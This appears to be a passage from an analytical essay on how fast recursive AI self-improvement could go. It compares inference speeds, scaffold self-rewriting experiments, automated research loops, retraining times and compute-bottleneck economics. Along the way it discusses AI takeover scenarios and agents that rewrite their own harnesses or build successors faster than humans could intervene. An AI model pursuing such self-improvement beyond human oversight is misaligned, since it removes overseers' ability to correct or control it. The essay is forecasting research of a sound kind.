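One of the fastest versions of a leading model is GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips, which generates up to 750 tokens a second, 14 times its standard speed, according to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026). GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, has an Ultrafast mode on Nvidia chips. It runs at up to eight times the standard speed, according to Harris (2026) in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, and peaks at 300 tokens a second, according to a computer-written news brief, DoNews' *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast服务层级* (2026). Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, reaches nearly 1,000 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware.

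Smaller models are faster. Willison (2026), a programmer who logs AI speeds, records more than 1,200 tokens a second for GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a small OpenAI model for programming. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports 1,459 tokens a second for the open model GPT-OSS 120B on the first chip of OpenAI's own. A chip from the Canadian startup Taalas is the fastest of all, running Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, at 17,000 tokens a second.

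| Model | Hardware | Tokens a second | Microseconds per token | Time for 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast | Nvidia | 300 | 3,300 | 33 seconds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast | Cerebras | 750 | 1,300 | 13 seconds |
| Kimi K2.6 | Cerebras | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 seconds |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | Cerebras | 1,200 | 830 | 8 seconds |
| GPT-OSS 120B | OpenAI's Jalapeño | 1,459 | 690 | 7 seconds |
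| Llama 3.1 8B | Taalas HC1 | 17,000 | 59 | 0.6 seconds |

The last column shows how long a 10,000-token chain of reasoning, or about 7,500 words, would take. GPT-5.6 Sol needs 13 million microseconds, or 13 seconds. Even the Taalas chip needs more than the quarter of a second a person takes to press a button. In a quarter of a second, Sol writes about 190 tokens, roughly a paragraph.

People speak about two and a half words a second and Sol writes about 560, so Sol produces words about 225 times faster. This comparison is rough because people don't think only in words and a model may do a good deal of work on each token. Still, it suggests that the model is hundreds of times faster, while comparing clock ticks with neuron firings suggested 30 million times.

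The advantage in finished work is smaller still, because an AI agent also has to run programs and wait for the results. Er reports that on GDPval, a set of realistic office tasks, Ultrafast mode made Sol 5.6 times faster from start to finish. If its tokens came 14 times faster throughout, Amdahl's law implies that about 12% of the original time was not spent producing tokens. In that case, even instant tokens would have made the work less than nine times faster.

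The Taalas chip is fast because its model is built into the hardware, but this also makes it a poor candidate for self-improvement. heise's *AI inference cast in silicon* describes the chip as a technology demonstrator. According to Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, users can still adjust the model with adapters, which are extra weights added to the original ones. But the original weights are fixed, so an AI would need a new chip to change them.

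### Fewer steps, or cheaper ones

Today's models may be a poor guide to the speed of later ones. No law requires a model to use 10,000 tokens to produce a good idea, or 100 billion weights to produce each token. The human brain recognizes a face in far fewer than a hundred steps. Yudkowsky thought it very plausible that the first AIs would take many more sequential steps than they needed, and that better algorithms or more hardware would make them hugely faster. He expected much less from faster processors, whose sequential speed had hardly risen since 2004.

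Engineers have found ways to generate more than one token per pass. In speculative decoding, which Cerebras uses for Kimi K2.6, a quick method drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass. When the draft is right, that pass produces several tokens. The gain is largest when the text is easy to predict, so a surprising new idea would benefit less than routine code.

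Diffusion models go further by filling in many tokens per pass. In a simple explanation that Willison passes on, the computer starts with a text made entirely of blanks, fills in perhaps a tenth of them, and runs the model again on the result. Ten passes complete the text, whether it is a hundred tokens long or a thousand. Willison got at least 500 tokens a second from Google's DiffusionGemma in June 2026, which is fast but slower than several models that write one token at a time.

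It isn't clear how much producing several tokens per pass can speed up reasoning. Tokens from the same pass can't build on one another, so if the tenth line of a proof depends on the ninth, a model that fills in both at once is guessing at the tenth. But the model may do several steps of reasoning inside one pass, and a future AI may not need to write out its reasoning.

AI is also starting to speed itself up in small ways. OpenAI reports that its models wrote new code for a few selected parts of one model, GPT-OSS, on the Jalapeño chip, and that those parts ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than the versions written by human experts.

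Cutting Sol's 10,000-token chain from 13 seconds to one microsecond would require a speed-up of about 13 million times. If a better design needed a hundred times fewer steps and made each one a hundred times faster, the chain would still take about 1,300 microseconds. But nearly 190 such chains could run one after another within a human reaction time.

### Slow for the machine, fast for everyone else

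Writers on AI measure a fast mind's thinking in "subjective time", the time a person would need to do the same thinking. The term needn't imply that the machine experiences anything. If an AI thinks a hundred times faster than a person, a year of subjective time passes in 3.7 days.

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, uses the same hundredfold speed-up to argue that a takeoff could be fast by our clocks but slow by the machine's. He argues that new ideas in AI research come one at a time because each depends on understanding the results of the last. A million extra copies of the AI would therefore speed up routine work, but only faster thinking would bring the next big idea much sooner.

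Liang's model doesn't quite establish that insight has to come in sequence. It describes human effort in work done with AI, and treats a task as a long list of decisions, some of which are too new for the AI to make alone. He then applies the same reasoning to an AI doing its own research. But the model assumes that the decisions are roughly independent, and a million copies of the AI could make independent decisions at the same time. The claim that insight must be sequential rests mostly on how research has gone so far.

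Yudkowsky thought that science gains much more from an extra decade than from extra scientists. He also cited a 1999 chess game in which Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people on the internet, with about 5,000 voting on a typical move. Yet he blamed much of the limited benefit of adding people on their poor ability to work together. The team couldn't copy a strong player's skill to everyone else, as AIs could.

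Liang finds it reassuring that new abilities would come one at a time, because there would be warning signs. Whether people would have time to notice them depends on how fast the AI thinks. It would do a year's worth of human thinking in a few days at a hundred times human speed, and in 32 seconds at a million times.

Yudkowsky jokes about this difference by imagining an AI that took over the world in only four days of human time but complains that it had to wait "twenty thousand subjective years" for its custom-ordered proteins to arrive. That works out at 1.8 million times human speed, so a microsecond would hold less than two seconds of thought.

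Yudkowsky suggests looking at what happens at night to tell whether thinking or waiting holds a field back. If a laboratory closes so that its researchers can sleep, faster researchers would speed it up. Big telescopes and particle accelerators keep running because the limit is time on the equipment. OpenAI's researchers commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results the next morning. The company says that Ultrafast mode is starting to let them fit several rounds into a working day. If that means four rounds in eight hours, each takes two hours, or about seven billion microseconds.

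## How long it takes to change an AI system or build a better one

Once an AI has thought of an improvement, carrying it out can take seconds, as with replacing a sentence in a prompt, or years, as with building a chip factory. Ord suspects that the fastest changes affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at AI research. If so, an AI that kept improving itself would have to wait for the slower changes. Several experiments from 2026 bear on whether he is right.

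### Learning in less than a microsecond

Some neural networks can already update their weights in under a microsecond. *Ultrafast On-Chip Online Learning via Spline Locality in Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (Hoang, Gupta and Harris, 2026) presents networks designed for field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits users can rewire. When a measurement arrives, the network makes a prediction, compares it with the right answer and corrects its weights. The prediction and the correction each take less than a tenth of a microsecond.

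These networks are tiny. One has 13 weights and follows a curve that abruptly changes shape twice. It updates only four of its weights for each new point, which is part of why it is so fast. Another has 273 weights and reads the state of a quantum bit from a drifting signal. It was right 92.8% of the time, while a conventional network of about the same size did no better than chance. Hoang and colleagues estimate that the prediction and the correction would each still take less than a microsecond with more than 100,000 weights, but a model with a trillion weights is ten million times larger than that.

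Hoang (2026), in *Position*, explains that speed matters because the parts of a quantum computer drift constantly, so a network trained a moment ago may already be out of date. Hoang wants chips that can recalibrate in a microsecond, because silicon quantum bits keep their state for only about ten microseconds. But learning takes more memory than predicting, since the network has to store intermediate results and corrections, and the amount grows quickly with the network's size. Nearly all networks on such fast chips still learn on slower processors and then stay fixed.

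No person could step in between two of these updates, so learning in machine time is possible. But a takeoff needs a system that can improve how it learns. This network can't change its structure or learning rule, which the researchers chose beforehand, and getting better at reading a quantum bit doesn't make it better at learning. Much of its learning just keeps up with changes in its data. In another test, the researchers slowly rotated images of handwritten digits. A network that kept learning still recognized about 80% of them, while one that had stopped learning could reliably recognize only about 20%.

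### Rewriting the code around the model

An AI can rewrite its own scaffold, which recent papers usually call a harness, about as fast as it can write. Five hundred lines of code come to roughly 5,000 tokens, and GPT-5.6 Sol in its fastest mode can write that many in seven seconds.

Ord expects an agent that keeps redesigning its scaffold around an unchanged model to stall. Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, tested almost exactly this. In each round, a model attempted 60 tasks, read the records of its attempts and rewrote the program that was running it. The new program then ran the model in the next round, including during the next rewrite. The first version was only 49 lines long. After five rounds, GPT-5.6 Sol had added ways to shorten long outputs, compress its history and get an independent review of its work. Its average score on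 tasks it hadn't practised had risen by about 5 points to roughly 61, level with its score using Codex, the scaffold that OpenAI's engineers had built for the same model. A smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, ended up slightly worse than it started.

The five rounds took 9 to 14 hours, or two to three hours each, and running the tasks accounted for nearly all the cost. *Evo-Bench* (2026) budgeted 24 hours for ten rounds, which is a similar pace. A full round therefore takes hours, even though writing a new scaffold takes only seconds.

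Other trials produced similar gains and some losses. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, tested sixteen agents with scaffolds that had evolved in this way. The change in success rate from the starting version ranged from −2.2 to +6.6 points. All sixteen agents failed some tasks that their starting versions could do. One gained 5.2 points overall but failed ten tasks that its starting version had completed at least once in eight tries. The highest-scoring agents were not the best starting points for further improvement, which counts somewhat against the idea that each better system will be better at making the next one.

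The gains can be much larger when the starting scaffold suits the task badly. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Zhou (2026) let a model rewrite both its scaffold and its strategy for rewriting the scaffold. The model's progress rose by 39, 33 and 25 percentage points in three text-based games, but it didn't improve at all in NetHack, a difficult dungeon game. Zhou concludes that a new scaffold can't make up for abilities the model itself lacks.

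Some of these loops also seem to stall, but the evidence is mixed. In one of the games in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), an agent's best score rose from 27.5 to 50 by the third of seven readings in a twelve-hour run, then stopped rising. In *Evo-Bench*, GLM-5.2 levelled off after 36 hours, while Qwen3.7-Max was still improving at 48. No one has run such a loop for months with the strongest models. Xu's stronger models gained more than the weaker ones, so the ceiling may rise with each new model, though someone has to train that model first.

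### Changing the model itself

*SIA* (2026) assumes that scaffold edits will eventually stop producing gains. Its agent edits the scaffold until that happens, and only then starts to change the model's weights.

One way to change the weights is fine-tuning, which gives a finished model extra training on selected examples. In an experiment in *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), an agent that was trying to improve a model got its first test score after 6.9 minutes. It then took 42 seconds to decide on a new training method and about three more minutes to write the program. Each round of fine-tuning needed about 10 minutes of training and 40 minutes of judging the results. Thinking and writing infinitely fast would have saved the agent less than four minutes of its first hour.

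Reinforcement learning changes the weights through practice. The model attempts tasks, a program grades the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds more likely. In *Athanor* (2026), an agent did this sort of research by itself, and one of its runs completed 25 steps in 2 hours and 40 minutes, or 6.4 minutes a step. The agent then checked the model's answers for endless repetition by testing how far the last 6,000 characters would compress. The model was repeating itself when it always picked the most probable next token, as most of the tests required. So the agent rewrote the training program to include some practice under that condition and started again.

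Faster chips would shorten these steps, but the model has to finish an attempt before a grader can score it. At Sol's top speed, an attempt of 10,000 tokens takes at least 13 seconds to generate, and the model can't learn from it before then.

Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection and acquires most of its knowledge. It can be quick for a small model. Andrej Karpathy's training program nanochat takes a small chat model through pretraining and all the later stages in under four hours, on one machine with eight graphics chips, for about $100, according to *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025). A leading model took about three months to train in 2025, according to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

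The time needed to train a model to any given level of capability keeps falling. The blogger adlrocha reports in *Auto-research* that OpenAI's GPT-2 took 168 hours to train in 2019, and that by early 2026 nanochat could match it in about two hours. Better hardware and better methods together cut the time by a factor of more than eighty. But developers have normally used such gains to train more capable models, so the newest models still take months to train.

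### New chips and new factories

A fast AI might design a better chip in an afternoon, but chip makers would still have to fit the new technology into their factories and produce enough chips to matter. Forethought expects that to take many months, and building a new factory takes years.

Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) cites interviewees who guessed that a chip-designing AI thinking a hundred times faster than people might increase computing power per dollar by 1.5 to 4 times within a year. A "perfect" design for a graphics chip might increase it by 10 to 100 times or more. Forethought also expects the delays to shrink if AI finds quicker ways to build things, but improvement through better chips would not approach machine timescales unless a factory could be built in minutes.

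These are the changes from fastest to slowest:

| Change | What it alters | How long it takes now | How far it can improve the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates in a tiny network | 13 to a few hundred weights | Under 1 microsecond | Keeps one narrow skill up to date |
| New prompts and tools | Text and code around a fixed model | Seconds to write, 2 to 3 hours a round with trial tasks | A few points on hard tests, sometimes much more, and nothing where the model is too weak |
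| Fine-tuning | The model's weights, using selected examples | 10 minutes of training a round in a small experiment, days or more for a leading model | Better performance on the chosen kinds of task |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's weights, using graded attempts | About 6 minutes a step in a small experiment | Better performance wherever a program can grade the results |
| Pretraining | Nearly all the weights, and the design if wanted | Under 4 hours for a small model, about 3 months for a leading one | Most of what a model knows, with room for perhaps a trillionfold gain in efficiency |
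| New chip designs | The hardware for training and running AI | Many months | Perhaps a millionfold |
| New chip factories | The number of chips | Years | Perhaps a hundred thousandfold with energy collected on Earth |

The first five rows fit Ord's suspicion fairly well, but the last two don't. In Forethought's estimates, which are very uncertain, software changes faster than hardware and has more room to improve. Forethought supposes that the first AI to match the best people might take 10^29 operations to train. A person's learning takes the equivalent of about 10^24, so training could become 100,000 times more efficient before it matched the brain. After that, it might become another ten million times more efficient.

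Most of the room for software improvement that Forethought finds is in more efficient training. An AI can only benefit from that by training a model, in a cycle that takes months, whereas it can rewrite prompts and tools in seconds. Forethought expects developers to start with the quickest improvements and move to slower ones as those run out. The cycles would then get longer over time, unless the AI also sped up the slow changes.

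Forethought also suggests that the effective computing power behind AI training, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, might in theory double about once a day at the fastest. That would be about a hundred times faster than its recent pace, but about 86 billion times slower than one doubling per microsecond.

### Does retraining block an explosion?

Tom Davidson concluded in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) that retraining would slow an explosion but not stop it. He was addressing the objection that software could not improve explosively if every better model needed three months of training.

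Davidson's answer, as in his work with Eth, is to shorten training runs, and here he estimates how much that slows the acceleration. Suppose AI software efficiency has to double five times before research goes twice as fast, which is roughly his best guess. Developers can use a sixth doubling to train an equally good model with half the computing power, and so in half the time. It therefore takes six doublings instead of five to make both research and training twice as fast. Progress still accelerates, but each step of the acceleration takes about 20% longer.

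Retraining causes a bigger delay in faster intelligence explosions. If one doubling of efficiency were otherwise enough to double the pace of research, retraining would raise the requirement to two.

Davidson also built a simple simulation in which AI suddenly takes over AI research at a time when training runs last 100 days. Under one set of assumptions, software efficiency goes to infinity in about 5 months if every improvement takes effect at once, and in about 16 months if models need retraining. Shortening the first training run to 30 days reduces the 16 months to about 10. Under his most extreme assumptions, with a 100-day first run, it takes 1.3 months without retraining and 4.6 months with it.

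The simulation and the 20% estimate differ mainly in when training runs get shorter. The 20% estimate applies if developers shorten runs gradually as AI takes over more of the research, so that runs are already short when the explosion begins. Both calculations depend on runs continuing to get shorter, but Ord expects them to reach a minimum length. Davidson also assumes that enough processors can share the work of a training run, and says that retraining could cause a much longer delay if they can't.

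An intelligence explosion is possible on these numbers, but not one with microsecond cycles. Cutting a 100-day training run to one microsecond means halving it 43 times, and each halving requires doubling efficiency. If all of Forethought's trillionfold improvement went into shortening training on the same hardware, a run would still take about nine microseconds, and the new model would be no smarter than the old one.

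The obvious way to avoid this delay is to improve a system without retraining it. Davidson's estimates leave out the effects of better tools, extra fine-tuning and more efficient ways to run a model, and he acknowledges that large gains from these might allow a very fast takeoff. The scaffold experiments mostly found gains of a few points, so it looks doubtful that better tools alone would be enough. The experiments provide little evidence about more efficient ways to run a model, which would let the same chips do more research at once.

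### A loop with five-minute cycles

In March 2026, Karpathy released "autoresearch", a program that lets an AI agent run experiments on a small language model without human help. According to Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, the agent edits the training code, trains the model for exactly five minutes and measures how well it predicts text it hasn't seen. It keeps the change if the score improves, then tries another. Every change gets the same training time, so the comparison is fair. The agent can run about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 overnight. Karpathy writes the agent's instructions and leaves the code to the agent.

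*'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent did 700 experiments in one two-day run and found 20 useful changes. Only 576 five-minute experiments fit into two days if run one at a time, so some must have overlapped or ended early. Applied to a larger model, the 20 changes cut training time by 11%. According to adlrocha, the time to train a model at the level of GPT-2 fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, and the agent fixed an omission that the code's developers had missed.

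Each cycle in autoresearch lasts five minutes, or 300 million microseconds. Useful changes came only about once every 2.4 hours, because the agent had to try 35 ideas for each one that helped.

Better judgement about what to try can save some of that time. *Rehearse* (2026) gave agents 100 half-hour experiments with Karpathy's nanochat code. One agent ran each idea it had. Another came up with several ideas and predicted which would work best before running one, and it also had a store to draw on. After 30 experiments, the second agent had improved the model's score by 8.9% and the first by 3.3%. The early lead was this large only with nanochat, where a single change made most of the difference. Still, the result suggests one way faster thinking could speed up research even if experiments take as long as ever.

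Autoresearch is an automated loop, but it doesn't yet improve the agent that runs it. The agent works on a model much smaller than its own, so by the hundredth experiment it can draw on earlier results, but its underlying model is no better. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) goes a little further. It keeps the five-minute experiments and uses reinforcement learning to train the agent that proposes them.

Karpathy expects all the leading AI companies to use loops like this. He imagines large groups of agents that test ideas on small models and then try the most promising on larger and larger ones. He admits that this is much more complicated than working on his 630 lines of code. The larger models would also take longer to train, so only the first stage would run in five-minute cycles. If the 11% saving carried over to a three-month training run, the run would finish about ten days early.

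### Improving itself or building a successor

Some people would not count an AI improving a different AI as self-improvement. The essay *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* describes an "easy" kind, in which AIs that do research develop other, better AIs, and a "hard" kind, in which an AI redesigns itself and keeps its memories and goals. Ord counts both as recursive self-improvement.

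Whether an AI rewrites itself or builds a new system on another machine makes little difference to the speed of a takeoff, because either result can start the next cycle. The two are also hard to separate in practice. Xu's agent edits its own code, but the new code takes effect only when a fresh session starts. An AI that edited a copy of its own weights would also be building a successor, and it could go back to the original if the edit went wrong. Keeping the original seems a sensible precaution, since all sixteen of Wang and colleagues' agents lost some of their abilities.

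An AI that could tell which of its weights to change would have a great advantage, because it could edit them directly and skip the training. Current models have no special insight into their own weights, so they have to find improvements much as human researchers do, by training a model and testing it.

A successor that will run on other machines also has to be copied to them. A fast network link carries 400 gigabits a second, or 50 kilobytes a microsecond. That is about 8,000 words, so a new set of instructions could be sent in a microsecond, not counting the time the signal takes to travel. A model with a trillion one-byte weights is a terabyte, which would take 20 seconds to send over the same link. Sending it in a microsecond would require 20 million such links.

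An AI could cut the 20 seconds to 20 milliseconds by sending the model over a thousand links instead of one. If the receiving machines already had the old model, the AI could send only the changes. An adapter with 100 million one-byte weights, for example, would take two milliseconds. The AI could also train the successor on the machines that were going to run it, which would leave hardly anything to send.

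Even the full 20 seconds is only about one part in 400,000 of a three-month training run, so a faster link would barely shorten today's cycles.

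## How long it takes to learn whether a change is an improvement

Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days, and only 20 led to useful changes. An AI that improves itself has to identify the useful changes before it builds on them. Suppose half of its changes raise its ability by 1% and the other half lower it by 2%. If it makes one change every microsecond and keeps them all, then after a thousand changes, or one millisecond, it will have 0.6% of its original ability. If it tests the same thousand changes and keeps only the good ones, it will have about 145 times its original ability.

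Smaller improvements take bigger tests to detect. Suppose an AI completes 60% of its tasks and a new version completes 70%. After about 200 trial tasks for each version, that difference is about twice the typical random error. If the new version completes only 61%, reaching the same ratio takes about 19,000 tasks for each version. Many of these tasks can run at the same time if there are enough computers.

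How long a test takes also depends on what the AI needs to know. It can check whether a program has become faster by running it, which takes only a short computation. To see whether a new design works, it has to train a model, which takes large-scale computing. In a real-world trial, it has to wait for something outside the machine, such as a patient's recovery.

| Test | What it can find out | How long it usually takes | Can the loop be closed? |
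|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check | Whether code runs faster, or a proof is valid | Under a microsecond to several minutes | Yes |
| Training experiment | Whether a new design makes a large model better | Minutes for a small model, days to months for a large one | Yes, if the computers are already there |
| Real-world trial | Whether a drug works, or a plan succeeds with people | Hours for an online advertisement, years for a drug | No |

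A generally capable AI needs skills from every row, since it would have to write programs, design better models and deal with people. A takeoff could start without the skills in the last row, because an AI only has to be good at AI research to improve AI, but that research relies heavily on training experiments.

### A test that takes a hundredth of a microsecond

Some improvement loops can run on machine timescales. For example, a program can sort five numbers by comparing fixed pairs of them and swapping any pair that is in the wrong order. A simple version makes ten comparisons. Nobody could test it on every possible list, but 32 tests are enough, because a theorem shows that any program of this type that correctly sorts all 32 lists of five zeros and ones will sort any list of five numbers. A processor can run the program on all 32 lists at once in about 30 operations, which take a hundredth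 of a microsecond.

In each cycle, a search program would move or remove a comparison at random, run the check, and keep the new version if it still sorted correctly and was no longer than the old one. It could complete dozens of cycles in a microsecond. The loop runs on its own, and no person could step in between two cycles. But sorting five numbers this way takes at least nine comparisons, so the search can eliminate only one. Eliminating it also doesn't make the search program better at searching.

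Quick checks can also help with AI research itself. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's agent for designing algorithms, found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1%. On a three-month training run, that saves almost a day.

Gains like this may come in a spurt and then stop. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making a finished model run faster, and less in designing new kinds of model. Amdahl's law applies here: if AI can improve only one of two processes that each account for half the cost of training, it can at most halve the cost. The room for improvement may also be small. If a piece of code already uses a chip at 50% of its full speed, nobody can make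 it more than twice as fast on that chip.

Even when a result can be checked quickly, an AI may take a long time to find one worth checking. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on an AI that solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. That is very fast for mathematics, but it is 317 billion microseconds. A computer can usually check a formal proof in seconds or minutes, so the AI would have spent nearly all of that time searching for the solution.

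### Automatic but slow

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. In the passage that Smith quotes, Patel argues that AI has overtaken the best people within a few years wherever it could practise thousands of times on problems with checkable answers, and that AI research has checkable answers too.

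He may well be right. A computer can automatically measure how well a new model predicts text, but it has to train the model first.

Suppose an AI has an idea for improving a model that takes three months to train. It first tests the idea with a thousandth of the computing, which takes about two hours on the same machines. Good results in small models often disappear in large ones, so if the idea looks promising, the AI runs a trial with a hundredth of the computing, which takes 22 hours, and then one with a tenth, which takes nine days. The AI might spend 20 seconds thinking of the idea and writing the code, then ten days testing it and another three months training the successor. It could do all of this without waiting for a person, but even if it thought infinitely fast, the cycle would be only 20 seconds shorter.

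Running the trials side by side wouldn't save time, because they would have to share the same chips. A thousand of the smallest trials, at two hours each, would take about three months in a row. If the machines ran them all at once, each trial would get a thousandth of the chips and take about three months. The AI would learn more from doing them in a row, because it could use each result to choose the next trial.

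Almost no training can be done in a microsecond. In that time, a data centre with 100,000 chips does as much work as one chip does in a tenth of a second. Training Karpathy's small nanochat model takes eight chips up to four hours, or about 115,000 seconds of work for one chip. To train it in a microsecond, a company would need more than 100 billion chips and a way to divide the work perfectly among them.

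AI companies already use a lot of computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took up 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, leaving 10% for the final training runs of released models. If AI researchers produced a hundred times as many ideas, most would have to wait for computing power to test them. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay from the early days of ChatGPT, predicted this problem for an "army of virtual AI researchers".

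### Can more thinking replace computing power?

A better researcher might need fewer experiments, because she could drop bad ideas earlier or learn as much from a small trial as her colleagues do from a large one. The dispute over whether limited computing power would hold back an intelligence explosion is largely about how far this kind of skill can substitute for computing power.

Economists measure it with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a company that wants to keep its costs down will use about σ% more computing per researcher. A high σ means that it can easily replace one with the other. Whitfill and Wu use a standard formula for total research effort. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

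F = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is computing power for research and L is the amount of thinking. Suppose both start at 1, and then AI supplies a million times more thinking while the computing power stays the same:

| σ | Research effort with a million times more thinking |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 250,000 |

If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, however much thinking the AI does. Whitfill and Wu show that software alone could then cause an explosion only if ideas became easier to find so quickly that even a fixed number of human researchers could set it off, which they consider fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, an explosion looks at least possible.

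Before Whitfill and Wu's study, there was hardly any evidence about the size of σ. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes the research group Epoch, which knew of no good estimate. Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending from 2014 to 2024, and got two contradictory answers.

Over that decade computing became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies used far more of it per researcher. This suggests that they could easily substitute one for the other, and gives a σ of 2.58. But the models also became much bigger. If useful experiments have to be nearly as big as the best current models, then each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, yet the companies didn't cut back on experiments, and the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the economic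 model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

Neither number deserves much confidence. They come from only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research always used a third as much computing as training did. If that ratio changed, both estimates could be wrong, and they warn that the second could be badly wrong. The OpenAI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite implies that experiments used nine times as much computing as final training runs, though it may measure different things. The higher estimate also fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the tipping point, when Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices in another way.

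Better software could ease the shortage by reducing the computing that both AI researchers and experiments need. If it halves that amount, the same chips can run twice as many of each. This doesn't help in Whitfill and Wu's second version, because they measure experiments against the best current model. Better software makes that model more advanced too, and experiments have to keep up with it. A company trying to reduce the computing needed for a model of fixed ability wouldn't have this problem, so it might get an explosion in efficiency before one in intelligence.

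The two versions would also matter less if AI kept getting better at predicting large models from small ones. Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage doesn't affect whether an explosion can happen. If a trial a thousandth the size is always good enough, the company can run a thousand times as many, but it still runs out of computing power. More thinking could overcome that limit only if trials kept shrinking relative to the models they were used to predict. In reply to critics, Whitfill adds that σ may change as AI takes over the research, so a takeoff might begin and then stall.

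The case σ = 1 lies between the two estimates. Here the size of the effect depends on the share of research spending that goes on thinking, and the tipping point comes when the returns to research, multiplied by that share, exceed 1. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes the share to be 70%, the figure for American research and development as a whole. But OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research computing in 2024, according to a news report that Whitfill cites, which makes the share 41%. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* puts it at about a third.

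Forethought's median estimate of the returns, 1.4, is too low to reach the tipping point with any of the three shares. It gives 0.98 with the highest share, 70%, and 0.47 with the lowest. The top of Forethought's range, 2.4, would be enough with the 70% share but not with the other two. These figures are evidence against an explosion driven by thinking alone, but they are not decisive because they describe how companies spent their money when people did the research.

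### When ideas get harder to find

Even with unlimited computing power for tests, each improvement may be harder to find than the last. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting any fish back. The first fish caught are near the surface and easy to fool. The remaining fish are deeper and cleverer, so the wait between catches grows from minutes to days.

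Thorstad, a philosopher, gives examples from several fields. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to keep computer chips improving at the same pace grew eighteenfold.

He also argues that the burden of proof lies with people who predict an explosion, because their prediction requires extremely fast growth to continue until machines are far more intelligent than people. Fast growth often slows down. A famous 1960 projection had the world's population reaching infinity by 2026, but population growth later slowed.

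The chip example does not rule out an explosion, however. If chips doubled in capacity every two years from 1971 to 2014, they became about three million times better, while the research effort grew only eighteenfold. Suppose that AIs running on a fixed number of those chips had done all the research. Their capacity for thinking would have grown about three million times, when eighteenfold growth was enough to keep up the pace. If research needed only thinking, progress would have accelerated enormously. Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, but an explosion can still happen if researchers multiply faster than the difficulty grows. Chip research also needs factories and laboratories, though, and the extra thinking would not by itself have made those faster.

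Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether today's AI makes research productive enough to offset the growing difficulty of making further improvements. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Raising the index by one point requires software that is about 15% more efficient. Software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they estimate that a 15% efficiency gain takes about 15% more research effort. A one-point gain therefore supplies the extra effort needed for the next only if it makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Using reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, they estimate that the actual increase has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared.

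At a return of 9%, each one-point gain produces another 0.6 points. A one-point gain from outside the loop, such as a new batch of chips, would eventually become 2.5 points, because 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 and so on adds up to 2.5. The feedback would more than double the original gain but would not cause an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues add that the return has been rising recently, so it could soon cross 15%.

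The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. At its current strength, a one-point gain would grow to only 1.1 to 1.25 points. According to Smith's summary, Naam's reasons are that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short stretches of research, that each gain in AI ability speeds up research less than the one before, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing.

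Naam also saw no sign yet that AI progress was accelerating. Evidence against this appeared within six weeks, when the research group METR reported on its investigation inside Anthropic. Progress there had roughly doubled in speed since October 2025, according to *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. The report relies on Anthropic's own measure of ability and on data that outsiders can't see, but it is hard to reconcile with a feedback loop as weak as the one Naam describes.

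Progress can accelerate even while improvements become more expensive. According to Smith, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found both happening in AI research. The acceleration can continue as long as spending rises faster than costs. A self-improvement loop inside one data centre would have no growing budget, so its own improvements would have to offset the rising costs. Even if they did, each new model might take months.

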